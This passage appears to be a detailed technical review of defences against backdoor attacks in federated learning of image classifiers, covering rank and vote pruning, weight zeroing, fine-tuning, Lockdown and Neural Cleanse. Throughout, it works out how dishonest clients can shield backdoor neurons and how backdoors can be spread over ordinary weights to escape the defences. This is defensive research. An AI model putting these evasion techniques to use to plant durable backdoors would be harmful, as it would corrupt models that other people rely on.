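The published notation is not always consistent with this. In the conference paper's text, clients list neurons in decreasing order of activation, but its diagram and the preprint both give rank 1 to the least active neuron. More seriously, the vote formula requires each client's votes to average $p$ over the layer, but a client that prunes a share $p$ and marks the kept neurons with a 1 produces votes that average $1-p$. With 50 neurons and $p=0.7$, each client keeps 15 neurons according to the text and 35 according to the formula. The two agree only at $p=0.5$. The preprint describes the votes in words and matches the text, so the formula is probably wrong.

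Votes also carry less information than ranks. Ten clients can produce only 11 different vote shares, so many of the 50 neurons in a layer must tie, and neither paper gives a rule for breaking ties. A neuron that is inactive on every client's data gets the same score as one that every client places just below the cutoff.

### Five neurons, five clients, one liar

In this example, a layer has five neurons, A to E, and a backdoor on neuron B, which is nearly inactive on clean images. Clients 1 to 4 are honest and client 5 is the attacker. The table shows each client's ranks, with two versions of client 5's report.

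| Neuron | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5, honest | Client 5, lying | Mean rank, all honest | Mean rank, one lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

With honest reports, the server prunes B first. The lie raises B's mean rank by 0.8, so the server prunes A first and B second. The backdoor is still removed if the network can spare two neurons, but it survives if the network can spare only one.

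Suppose the same clients vote with a pruning rate of 40%, so each marks two neurons for pruning. With honest reports, A receives one keep vote, B none, C four, and D and E five each. When client 5 lies, it votes to keep B and to prune A and C. A and B then have one keep vote each and C has three, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the server prunes B, the backdoor neuron, first or second.

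### How far liars can move a rank

A liar can change its own rank for a neuron by at most $P-1$ places, from 1 to $P$. The server divides by $N$, so $m$ liars can shift a neuron's mean rank by at most

$$\frac{m(P-1)}{N}$$

One dishonest client among ten can shift a neuron's mean rank by up to 4.9 in a layer of 50 neurons and up to 51.1 in a layer of 512.

Federated rank learning, a training method that Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed in *FRL*, has the same limit. Clients rank the connections of a network whose random weights never change, and the server adds up the ranks to decide which connections to keep. Sending ranks limits the damage a malicious client can do but does not remove it. On CIFAR-10, attackers who reversed their rankings lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0% when they made up 10% of the clients, and to 69.5% when they made up 20%. With plain averaging,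 accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing, in both cases.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* that $m$ lying clients can push a connection across the boundary between kept and removed only if its total rank from honest clients lies within $m(P-1)$ of that boundary, where $P$ is now the number of connections. Dividing by the number of clients gives the bound above. With one lying client among 25, about 11% of the connections were vulnerable on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. When 40% of the clients lied, all the connections were vulnerable.

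One reason Wu and colleagues give for preferring votes is that malicious rankings gain influence as a layer gets more neurons. This is true only if influence is measured by the number of places a malicious client can move a neuron. As a share of the list, the largest shift barely changes, from 9.8% with 50 neurons to almost 10% with 512. A malicious client can move a neuron more places in a wider layer, but the neuron also has to move further to be safe from pruning.

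What matters more is the distance between the backdoor neuron and the neurons that the model needs. Suppose that every honest client ranks a needed neuron $c$ exactly $g$ places above a backdoor neuron $b$. The liars give $b$ the top rank and $c$ the bottom one. Then $b$ ends up above $c$ if

$$(N-m)\,g < m(P-1)$$

The table applies both formulas to ten clients.

| Liars among ten clients | Largest shift in mean rank, 50 neurons | Largest shift in mean rank, 512 neurons | Largest honest gap $g$ that liars can overturn, 50 neurons |
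|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 51.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 102.2 | 12 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 153.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 204.4 | 32 |
| 5 | 24.5 | 255.5 | 48 |

In the digit experiments, pruning removed between 30 and 40 of the 50 channels. To survive, a backdoor channel at the bottom of the order would have to move above at least 30 others, which takes four or five lying clients if the honest clients agree. A single lying client can save only a channel already close to the pruning cutoff.

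The last column assumes that honest clients agree perfectly, but false rankings have more effect when honest clients disagree. Disagreement bunches the mean ranks together in the middle of the scale, so a small shift moves a neuron past many others. In the extreme case, where ten clients' rankings of a 50-neuron layer are unrelated, the mean ranks center on 25.5 with a standard deviation of about 4.6, and a shift of 4.9 moves a typical neuron past more than a third of the layer. With 512 neurons, the standard deviation is about 47 and the shift is 51.1, so the fraction is nearly the same. Clients with very different data therefore make false rankings a greater concern than wide layers do.

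A client that lies in its report loses little by spreading the backdoor over several neurons. It can give only one neuron rank 50, but it can give ten backdoor neurons ranks 41 to 50, which average 45.5.

### Voting and the majority claim

One lying client can raise a neuron's share of votes to keep it by at most $1/N$. In majority-vote pruning, the server sorts neurons by this share and prunes in that order until accuracy drops, with no cutoff at half the votes. Wu and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to capture a majority of the clients to manipulate the result, but this would follow only if the server kept every neuron with more than half the votes.

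What counts, then, is whether the backdoor neuron gets more votes than some neuron the model needs. Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the numbers of honest clients that vote to keep the backdoor neuron $b$ and the needed neuron $c$. All $m$ liars vote to keep $b$ and to prune $c$. The server then prunes $c$ before $b$ if

$$m > h_c - h_b$$

If the honest clients are unanimous, $h_c = N-m$ and $h_b = 0$, so the condition becomes $m > N-m$ and the liars need a majority. If the honest clients disagree, the liars only need to outnumber the difference, $h_c - h_b$.

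Clients normally disagree when each holds only a few classes. With ten clients and three digits each, an average of three clients hold any given digit. Suppose channel $c$ responds only to zeros, and only the three honest clients with zeros in their data vote to keep it. Four lying clients out of the ten can then place a fully dormant backdoor channel after $c$ in the pruning order. The server removes $c$, accuracy on zeros collapses, and pruning stops before it reaches the backdoor channel. If only one honest client has zeros, two lying clients are enough.

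Ranking does slightly worse than voting in this example. Suppose, using invented ranks, that the three clients with zeros rank $c$ 45th, the other honest clients rank it 10th, and every honest client ranks $b$ 5th. Three lying clients can then put $b$ above $c$ under ranking, but they could only tie the vote.

Mozaffari and colleagues also analysed a true majority vote, in which the server keeps a connection only if more than half of the clients want it. Let $q$ be the probability that an honest client votes to keep a useful connection, $\alpha$ the share of malicious clients, who reverse their votes, and $n$ the number of clients. The probability that the vote wrongly removes the connection is at most

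$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n\,q(1-q)}{\big(n\,(q+\alpha(1-2q)-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)^2}}$$

With ten clients and one attacker, the bound is about 15% when $q=0.9$. If the honest clients agree less, at $q=0.6$, it rises to 97%, which guarantees almost nothing.

Adding clients does not necessarily improve the pruning order. *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote* (2021), which has clients vote on binary weights, proves that the chance of a wrong result shrinks exponentially with the number of clients. The proof assumes that clients err independently and that their average error rate is below one half. A useful channel that only three clients in ten vote to keep fails the second condition. Recruiting more clients with the same mix of data makes the channel's removal more certain, which reduces clean accuracy even if every client reports honestly.

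### When the server stops pruning

If the server has a validation set, it prunes and tests by itself. Wu and colleagues write that it should choose the largest pruning rate that leaves acceptable accuracy, but their pseudocode returns a model with one neuron too many removed. Each pass of the loop removes one more neuron and measures accuracy. If accuracy is at or below the threshold, the loop ends and the server returns the model it has just tested. It should return the previous one instead.

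The difference is a single neuron, but if the last removal takes out the only channel that detects a class, the returned model can no longer recognize that class. It is unclear whether the experiments used the pseudocode as printed. If they did, returning the failing model could explain part of the drop from 97.2% to 90.6% in the digit case where the model classifies a 3 as a 9, although other explanations are possible.

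The pseudocode sets a fixed floor for accuracy, but the experiments stopped pruning when accuracy fell by more than one percentage point between two consecutive tests. The experiments' rule can miss a slow decline that a fixed floor would catch. For example, five removals that each lower accuracy by 0.9 points would lower it by 4.5 points in total without triggering the rule. A small validation set is a problem for either rule, since a one-point drop on 200 images is only two images.

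Clients cannot falsify the server's own accuracy measurements, but they can influence which neuron it tests next. Because pruning stops at the first unacceptable loss, a dishonest client can protect a backdoor neuron by moving it later in the order or by moving an essential neuron earlier. Moving an essential neuron earlier protects every neuron that comes after it. The published algorithm stops when it reaches the essential neuron. A server could defend itself by restoring that neuron and trying the next one, though this would require more tests.

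Without an adequate validation set, the server has to choose a pruning rate from the accuracy figures that clients report. Wu and colleagues do not say how it should combine these figures, which matters because a single dishonest client can shift a mean. Suppose the server averages reports from ten clients, and the true accuracy stays at 98% as pruning goes from 10% to 20% of the layer. If one client reports 98% at the lower rate but falsely reports 80% at the higher one, the mean falls by 1.8 points to 96.2%. A rule that stops pruning after a drop of more than one point would then apply, even though the client did not manipulate the ranking.

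Taking the median would defeat this lie, since nine of the ten clients still report 98%. But a client that really has lost one of its three classes would also report a sudden collapse, and the median would ignore that report too. The server cannot distinguish that client from a liar without access to its data. A liar can also report perfect accuracy throughout, so that the server prunes too much and damages the model. An attacker who wants to sabotage the model might do this, though it makes little sense for one who wants people to use the backdoored model.

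### Tests with lying clients

Wu and colleagues tested attackers that rank the backdoor's neurons above the ones ordinary inputs need. They report that these rankings had almost no effect when attackers made up 10% of the clients, and attack success still fell significantly. They attribute this to the attackers being a minority and to each ranking or vote having limited influence.

The result fits the bound, since one lying client in ten can overturn a gap of only about five places out of 50. But it is weak evidence, because neither version of the paper gives figures for the test or makes clear whether attack success fell after pruning alone or only after the server zeroed extreme weights. A test with 10% malicious clients is also a poor guide to the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which four of the ten clients were malicious.

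A separate MNIST experiment with ten clients varied the number of attackers from one to ten. The attackers took part in both training and the defence. As their number grew, pruning stopped finding the backdoor's neurons. Wu and colleagues explain that the attackers' reports raised those neurons in the merged order, which protected them from pruning. The complete defence still reduced most attacks when attackers outnumbered honest clients, because its final step zeroes extreme weights without using client reports.

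This experiment does not show how much of the failure came from attackers lying in their reports. Each client averages activations over its training images, and an attacker's training images include triggered ones, which activate the backdoor's neurons. An attacker that follows the protocol therefore still reports those neurons as active. With more attackers, more clients also train the backdoor, which could make it stronger or spread it over more channels. Holding the trained model fixed and changing only the reports would separate these effects. Attackers could send honest rankings measured on clean images in one run and false rankings in another.

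The preprint suggests that the server could ask more clients for reports than took part in training, since reporting takes few resources. That would reduce the share of dishonest clients if the added clients are honest, but an attacker who can register many fake clients could use them to submit more false reports.

### What the reports cost and reveal

Rank-aggregation pruning needs one round of communication if the server has a validation set, and two if the clients must measure accuracy. Voting can need extra rounds because the server has to choose the pruning rate before the clients vote. Wu and colleagues found that rates between 30% and 70% worked well, but expect that a real server may have to try several rates.

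The reports are much smaller than model updates. A ranking of 512 neurons takes 576 bytes, at 9 bits per neuron, and a set of votes takes 64 bytes. One update to a network with 11 million weights takes about 44 megabytes at 32 bits per weight.

Wu and colleagues timed each stage and found that training time rose steeply with the difficulty of the task, while pruning time stayed the same on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attribute this to pruning needing only one round of communication, but that explanation leaves out computation. A client has to run all its images through the network once, which takes longer for a larger network, and a server that tests after every removal may have to process its validation set hundreds of times for a 512-channel layer. This computation is still small compared with training.

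Ranks and votes reveal less than activation averages would, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how much a server could still infer from them. The reports could reveal quite a lot about which classes a client holds. The server has the global model, so it can use a few public images of each digit to find the channels that respond mainly to zeros. A client that ranks those channels near the bottom probably has no zeros.

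The reports are large enough to allow this leak. There are 120 ways to choose three digits out of ten, so identifying a client's digits takes less than 7 bits. A ranking of 50 neurons can carry up to 214 bits, and votes that prune half of the neurons can carry about 47. Voting therefore reduces the capacity considerably, but leaves far more than is needed to identify a client's classes. If the clients are hospitals and the classes are diagnoses, that would be a serious disclosure.

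Secure aggregation could hide the individual reports. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a protocol in which clients add random masks to their numbers, and the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. The protocol should work for ranks and votes, because it accepts vectors of bounded whole numbers and both pruning rules need only the sums. This is an inference; Wu and colleagues do not propose it.

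*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) computes a majority vote on each coordinate of a model while keeping the devices' inputs hidden. It outputs only the result of each vote, but a pruning server needs the vote counts to sort the neurons.

Hiding the reports would weaken the protection against lying clients, just as hiding model updates makes malicious ones harder to detect. The bound of $m(P-1)/N$ assumes that every report is a valid ranking, with each number from 1 to $P$ appearing once. The server can easily check this if it sees each report, but not if it sees only their sum. A single lying client could then add 1,000 to the backdoor neuron's rank and move it to the end of the pruning order. Checking that the ranks add up to the right total would not help, because the client could subtract a total of 1,000 from other neurons' ranks.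 To prevent this, clients would have to prove cryptographically that their hidden reports are valid.

### Lockdown, where clients vote on weights

*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also lets clients vote on what to prune, but changes the training to make the votes more informative. The change was motivated by an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a pruning defence that scores channels by their weights alone. On a backdoored network trained in one place, the scores separated the suspicious channels from the others. On one trained by federated averaging, all the scores were close together, and the defence reduced attack success to around 30% only with heavy pruning, which lowered clean accuracy by about 35 points. Huang and colleagues call this poison-coupling and suspect that poisoned parameters are hard to identify once federated training has finished. The experiment raises doubts about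 pruning after training, but it does not directly test activation reports because the defence did not use activations.

In Lockdown, each client uses a private mask of zeros and ones to select the quarter of the weights it trains. By default, all clients start with the same mask.

1. It adds to its mask some of the weights with the largest gradients on its data, since changing those would reduce its error the most.
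2. It trains only the weights inside the mask.
3. It drops the same proportion of weights again, choosing those with the smallest magnitudes.
4. It sends the server the trained weights and the new mask.

The masks gradually adapt to each client's data. After 200 rounds the server treats the final masks as votes. It keeps each weight that appears in at least 20 of the 40 clients' masks and sets the rest to zero. The premise is similar to that of activation pruning: honest clients should not need weights that serve only the backdoor.

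In Lockdown, clients vote on individual weights, judging each by its magnitude and gradient, while in Wu and colleagues' method they vote on whole channels, judging each by its activation. Lockdown's server also differs in applying a fixed threshold of half the clients, so the majority claim applies more directly, but weights that only a minority of honest clients need are also at risk. Because its masks restrict training from the first round, Lockdown can't repair an existing model, which is what federated neuron pruning is meant to do.

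The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, four of which were malicious and had poisoned half of their data. On non-IID data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), Lockdown reduced attack success from 86.4% to 3.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 86.1%. When 40% of the clients were malicious, attack success was still at least 30 percentage points lower than under plain averaging. Sending only a quarter of the weights also cut total communication across all clients from 2.1 to 0.525 gigabytes per round.

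Huang and colleagues then tested Lockdown against two attacks designed for it. In the first, the attacker ignores the mask updates and keeps its starting mask. With the default settings, this attack succeeded on 63.5% of triggered images with IID data and 86.3% with non-IID data. Making all clients change their masks faster reduced these rates to 3.5% and 4.6%. In the second, the attacker knows which weights will survive the final vote and puts the backdoor there. This attack succeeded 44.7% of the time with IID data, and Huang and colleagues concede that Lockdown cannot cope with it. For non-IID data, they report the same three figures for both attacks, including 86.3% success, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The second attacker needs the final mask or the honest clients' masks, which Huang and colleagues consider a demanding requirement.

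## Zeroing extreme weights and retraining after pruning

Pruning alone left 13 of the 18 digit backdoors working when clients sent rankings, and 11 when they sent votes. Wu and colleagues therefore add a step that needs no client reports, in which the server sets unusually large weights in the last convolutional layer to zero. Before this step, the clients can train the pruned model for a few more rounds to recover clean accuracy.

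### Why a backdoor might need extreme weights

A 9 with a few altered pixels still looks like a 9, so the channels that recognise 9s still respond to it and raise the score for 9. The network gives the attacker's label only if the backdoor raises that label's score even more. Wu and colleagues assume that once pruning has removed the redundant channels, more of the remaining ones support the correct label than support the backdoor. The backdoor channels must then contribute more on average to outweigh the others, which they argue takes extreme inputs or extreme weights. The model normalises its inputs, which leaves extreme weights as the explanation.

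The best-supported part of this argument is that the backdoor must outweigh the true label. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) derives an inequality to this effect. Let $f(x)$ be the score of the attacker's label minus the score of the true label. Suppose that training has left $f$ below $-\tau$ on clean images and above $\tau$ on the same images with the trigger $\delta$. The trigger then has to shift the gap by more than twice the margin:

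$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) > 2\tau$$

A small trigger has to cause this shift through few pixels. If each of $n$ altered pixels can change by at most $c$, the gap's average slope with respect to them must be at least roughly $2\tau/(nc)$, so a one-pixel trigger needs nine times the slope of a nine-pixel one. But the slope sums the contributions of every path through the network from those pixels to the two labels, so it can be steep even if no single weight is large.

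The premise that more channels support the correct label than the attacker's has less evidence. Wu and colleagues say they observe this majority, but neither version of their paper includes a count of channels by the label they support. The premise has to concern the channels that respond to a given image, not every channel in the layer. Otherwise, a network with more channels for 9 than for 4 would satisfy it when the attacker relabels 9s as 4s but violate it when the attacker relabels 4s as 9s. On an image of a 9, most channels that detect 4s should stay inactive, although the two digits share some strokes.

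### The rule

The server computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the weights in the last convolutional layer. It keeps a weight $w$ only if

$$\mu - \Delta\sigma \;\le\; w \;\le\; \mu + \Delta\sigma$$

and sets every other weight to zero. $\Delta$ is the number of standard deviations that a weight may lie from the mean. The server starts with a large $\Delta$, which removes only the most extreme weights, and lowers it step by step until accuracy on the validation set falls below a threshold. It can also stop when the loss rises too far, which may show damage before any image changes its label.

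Like the pruning loop, the procedure as printed returns the first model that fails the accuracy test. The overshoot can be large here. If the weights follow a bell curve, lowering $\Delta$ from 2 to 1.5 raises the share of zeroed weights from about 5% to 13%.

The papers also leave open whether $\sigma$ includes the zeros of channels that the server has already pruned, and this choice can greatly change how many weights a given $\Delta$ zeroes. Suppose the server has pruned 35 of 50 channels and the remaining weights average about zero. Counting the zeros shrinks $\sigma$ to about 55% of the remaining weights' standard deviation, so $\Delta = 3$ puts the cutoff at about 1.6 of those standard deviations. If the remaining weights are normally distributed, this zeroes about 10% of them, compared with 0.3% when the pruned channels are excluded.

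### One large weight or many ordinary ones

In a simplified example, a layer has 100 channels with one weight each. Each channel multiplies its input, either 0 or 1, by its weight and adds the result to the score of one label. An image of a 9 activates five channels that add to the score for 9, each with a weight of 1, so 9 scores 5. The attacker wants the network to classify the image as a 1.

Suppose the trigger activates a single backdoor channel with a weight of 6, so label 1 scores 6 and wins. If the other 99 weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the layer has a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of about 0.78. With $\Delta = 3$, the server zeroes every weight above 2.4. This removes the weight of 6 but keeps the weights of 1, so the marked image scores 5 for label 9 and 0 for label 1.

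Now suppose that the trigger activates seven channels with a weight of 1 each, in a layer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The label 1 scores 7 and wins again, but none of these weights is extreme. Any $\Delta$ small enough to remove them also removes the five that recognise the 9. Pruning can help if some of the backdoor channels are dormant. If it removes three of them, the label 1 scores 4 and loses.

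Slightly larger weights would restore this backdoor. With weights of 1.3, the four remaining channels together score 5.2, and the weights survive because the cutoff at $\Delta = 3$ is 1.5. If the server lowers $\Delta$ to 2.5, the cutoff falls to 1.25, which removes these weights but keeps the weights of 1.

More generally, $k$ backdoor channels need an average weight above $m/k$ to outweigh $m$ channels of weight 1. They therefore need extreme weights only when they are far outnumbered. One channel against five needs a weight above 5, but four against five need an average weight just over 1.25.

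In real networks, a backdoor can also survive the rule in other ways. A filter in the last convolutional layer has many weights because it reads a patch from every channel of the previous layer, so its channel can reach a high output through the combined effect of ordinary weights. That output then passes to fully connected layers, whose weights the server never checks, and even a moderate output can have a large effect there.

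Some defences for single-owner models measure a channel's output instead of its weights. *MM-BD* (2022) builds on the observation that backdoors make some neurons in each layer produce abnormally large activations, and uses a few clean images to learn an upper limit for every neuron. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) chooses these limits to restrict the margin by which any label can win. Such a limit would catch a channel whose many ordinary weights add up to a large output, but it would miss seven channels with ordinary outputs. Setting the limits also requires clean images, which a federated server may not have.

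*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) uses no data and prunes channels with a high Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a channel's output can change as its input changes. For a filter applied at one position, the constant is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A filter with 25 weights of 0.4 has a constant of 2.0, and a filter with a single weight of 1.2 and zeros elsewhere has a constant of 1.2. The Lipschitz rule would prune the first filter sooner, while the rule of Wu and colleagues would zero the 1.2 and keep the 0.4s.

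### The test on network size

If a backdoor can use many channels instead of large weights, zeroing large weights should work better on a network with few channels to spare. Wu and colleagues tested this on digits by zeroing large weights, without pruning, in a small and a large network. The small network had 8 and 16 channels in its two convolutional layers, and the large one had 20 and 50. Each attack in the table uses one of the same 18 pairs of source digit and target label as before, and all figures except those in the first column are percentages.

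| Network | Weights zeroed, average | Clean accuracy, average | Attack success, average | Attack success, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 98.2 | 3.2 | 0, 19.3 |
| Large | 137 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 0.3, 99.2 |

The difference fits the argument well, although the experiment doesn't show where the backdoors were. The conference version reports the 42.5% average, while the 2020 preprint reports only that attack success does not decrease on the larger network.

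On the large network, 11 of the 18 attacks ended between 10% and 90%, whereas pruning alone had left every attack either below 7% or above 97%. Removing a few contributing weights may shrink the backdoor label's margin over the true label, so that the model still predicts the backdoor label on some images but not on others.

Zeroing and pruning also tended to work on different attacks. Pruning alone removed the backdoors that made the model classify a 9 as a 1 or a 2, but zeroing alone left them working more than 90% of the time. The backdoor that made it classify a 9 as a 0 worked every time after pruning but only 14.4% of the time after zeroing. Neither step alone was enough against the backdoor that made it classify a 4 as a 9, but the two together reduced its success rate to 27.1%. These comparisons may involve separately trained models, so chance differences between training runs could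 account for some of the contrast.

### What happens when Δ stays at 3

The test with five trigger sizes shows how much the choice of $\Delta$ matters. Wu and colleagues fixed $\Delta$ at 3 to compare the triggers fairly. The table shows the effect of zeroing after pruning.

| Pixels in the trigger | Weights zeroed | Change in clean accuracy from zeroing (points) | Attack success before and after zeroing |
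|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | −0.1 | 98.7%, 0.4% |
| 3 | 139 | +0.4 | 100%, 34.8% |
| 5 | 138 | −1.8 | 100%, 1.4% |
| 7 | 138 | +0.6 | 96.9%, 32.9% |
| 9 | 133 | −1.4 | 2.3%, 0.5% |

About a third of the three-pixel and seven-pixel attacks survived. Clean accuracy rose in both cases, so a server monitoring it could have continued to a smaller $\Delta$. Wu and colleagues say that an adaptive $\Delta$ would have lowered attack success for these triggers. The conference paper describes this as "continually increasing" $\Delta$, which must be a mistake, because a larger $\Delta$ zeroes fewer weights.

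The evidence for the adaptive procedure is a set of curves for two attacks, one that makes the model read a 9 as a 0 and one that makes it read a 9 as a 2. In both, attack success fell at large values of $\Delta$, before clean accuracy did. This is encouraging, but as with pruning, accuracy may fall before attack success if the backdoor depends on weights of ordinary size.

### Penalising large weights during training

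The server could instead discourage large weights from the start. L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and a coefficient $\lambda$ sets its strength. Wu and colleagues found that penalising every layer could reduce clean accuracy, so they penalised only the last convolutional layer. They trained on digits for 30 rounds with ten clients and an attacker that multiplied its update by 3, and tried $\lambda$ at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A strong enough penalty made the attack much harder but also reduced clean accuracy.

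The experiment doesn't address two weaknesses of this defence. A malicious client chooses its own training loss, so it can ignore the penalty, and only the honest clients' training pulls the large weights back down. The penalty also favours backdoors that the zeroing step would miss. One weight of 6 adds 36 to the penalty, while six weights of 1, with the same total, add only 6. An attacker who does apply the penalty would therefore tend to spread the backdoor over many ordinary weights.

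### Federated fine-tuning

After pruning, the server can send the smaller network back to the clients for more rounds of ordinary federated training. The server stops when validation accuracy no longer improves, which usually took about ten rounds in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

In Fine-Pruning, the single-owner method, fine-tuning is part of the defence because the owner trains only on trusted images. A federated server doesn't know which clients are malicious, so attackers also take part in fine-tuning. If pruning has damaged the backdoor, the network no longer gives the attackers' chosen label to their images marked with the trigger. The loss on those images is high, and training on them teaches the remaining channels to respond to the trigger. Honest clients have no marked images, so their training doesn't directly teach the network to ignore the trigger.

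Research on single-owner models suggests that this relearning can be quick. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that repaired models with low attack success regained the backdoor after fine-tuning on very few poisoned samples. It attributes this to the repair not moving the model far enough from its backdoored state. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that almost every defence it tested made a model easier to infect again. With one poisoned sample in a thousand, attack success after three epochs (passes through the data) reached 76.3% on a model repaired by one of these defences, compared with 2.3% on a model repaired by the paper's own fine-tuning method. Neither result comes from federated pruning, but both make a revival within ten rounds plausible.

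Fine-tuning without the attackers would not solve the problem quickly either. Lian and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and then continued training with honest clients only. Over 100 rounds, the success rate of a distributed attack fell from 86.4% to 43.6%. They had not pruned the models first, but the slow decline suggests that ten honest rounds would leave much of an intact backdoor in place.

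Wu and colleagues write that fine-tuning pushes attack success back to a high level, and they rely on the zeroing step to bring it down again. Their reasoning is again the majority argument, since the attackers now have fewer channels to work with. They report no attack success rates between fine-tuning and zeroing, so readers cannot tell how far the backdoor recovered in each case or how much of it the zeroing removed.

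### Results of the complete method

The table compares the final models with and without fine-tuning. Each figure is an average percentage over 18 attacks for MNIST and nine for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before defence | Pruning and zeroing | Pruning, fine-tuning and zeroing | Attack success before defence | Pruning and zeroing | Pruning, fine-tuning and zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
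| MNIST | 98.3 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.1 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 99.7 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 32.7 |

On the two harder datasets, zeroing extreme weights after pruning lowered attack success much further, from 23.6% to 1.9% on Fashion-MNIST and from 46.6% to 13.0% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point on each.

The effect of fine-tuning varies by dataset. On MNIST it recovered 2.5 points of clean accuracy and reduced attack success, perhaps because a more accurate model lets the server lower $\Delta$ further before accuracy falls to the threshold. On Fashion-MNIST it recovered 3.9 points and attack success rose by 4.5 points, which may be an acceptable trade. On CIFAR-10, pruning had cost only half a point of accuracy, so fine-tuning could recover little. It recovered 0.4 points, while attack success rose by almost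 20 points.

The abstract of the conference paper reports that average attack success on CIFAR-10 "drops more than 70%" with less than 2% loss of accuracy. This is true only without fine-tuning, when attack success fell by 74.6 points and accuracy by 1.3. With fine-tuning, attack success fell by 54.9 points. The introduction says that the method reduces average attack success on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST to less than 2%, but the average fell that low only on Fashion-MNIST without fine-tuning.

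The defence also did worse than its averages on some attacks. On MNIST without fine-tuning, the attacks that swapped 3 and 9 in either direction still succeeded 36.9% and 34.9% of the time. When the attacker made the model read a 9 as a 5, the defence reduced attack success to 14%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.5% to 86.6%. Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy to 94.6%. The most successful attack after fine-tuning, which made the model read a 3 as a 9, still worked 26.3% of the time.

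On CIFAR-10, the effect of fine-tuning varies with how well pruning worked for the same target. All nine attacks add a trigger to pictures of trucks, and the table groups them by how well pruning alone worked. Each entry is an average attack success rate in per cent.

| Target labels | After pruning | After pruning and zeroing | After pruning, fine-tuning and zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, deer, dog, ship | 7.6 | 8.7 | 47.9 |
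| Airplane, bird | 66.6 | 23.9 | 34.6 |
| Automobile, frog, horse | 85.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 |

Fine-tuning brought back the backdoors that pruning had removed, and zeroing did not remove them again. Where pruning had failed, zeroing worked equally well with or without fine-tuning. This may be because an intact backdoor already satisfies the attackers' training objective, so fine-tuning changes it little and the server can still find its large weights. A backdoor that pruning has removed must be learned again, and the attackers may then spread it over weights of ordinary size. The Fashion-MNIST results also fit this pattern. With fine-tuning, average attack success rose from 1.9% to 7.4% on the seven targets where pruning had worked, and from 1.7% to 3.0% on the other two. Wu and colleagues do not discuss the pattern. Inspecting the weights before and after fine-tuning would test the explanation.

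Some of the remaining attack success on CIFAR-10 is ordinary misclassification. The nine targets cover every wrong label a truck can receive, so if the model misclassifies about 28% of trucks, as it does images in general, the average success rate would be about 3% even without a backdoor. The attack therefore accounts for most of the 13.0% and nearly all of the 32.7%.

The 2020 preprint and the 2022 paper also report the same CIFAR-10 figures at this stage, but for different networks. This discrepancy matters more here than for pruning alone, because the argument for zeroing depends on how many spare channels the network has.

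### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

Wu and colleagues compare their method with Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed in 2019. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to images from other classes. An unusually small change suggests a backdoor, and the defender can use the reconstructed trigger to filter inputs, prune neurons or retrain the model to ignore it. Because the server can't use the clients' images, Wu and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the test set. They ran it with several learning rates and kept the result with the lowest attack success.

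| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, clean accuracy | Neural Cleanse, attack success | Complete method, clean accuracy | Complete method, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.0% | 3.8% | 96.9% | 4.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8% | 94.7% | 86.4% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 47.9% | 71.5% | 32.7% |

The comparison favours Neural Cleanse in some respects. A real server could not choose the run with the lowest attack success, because measuring attack success requires the trigger, and it would rarely have a whole test set of clean images. The complete method's figures include fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, its attack success on CIFAR-10 would have been 13.0%.

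However, the attacks may have put Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage. Each attack relabels images of a single class, while Neural Cleanse normally looks for a pattern that works on images of every class except the target. The real trigger might not work that broadly. That could help explain why Neural Cleanse did almost nothing on Fashion-MNIST, but the paper doesn't show the reconstructed triggers needed to check. It also doesn't say which of the three repairs the comparison used.

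### Random selection of clients

Wu and colleagues also tested the method on digits with only some clients taking part in each round. Five of the 50 clients were malicious, and the server chose 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 clients at random each round. The curves of clean accuracy and attack success during the zeroing step looked very similar in all five settings, and the defence still greatly weakened the attack.

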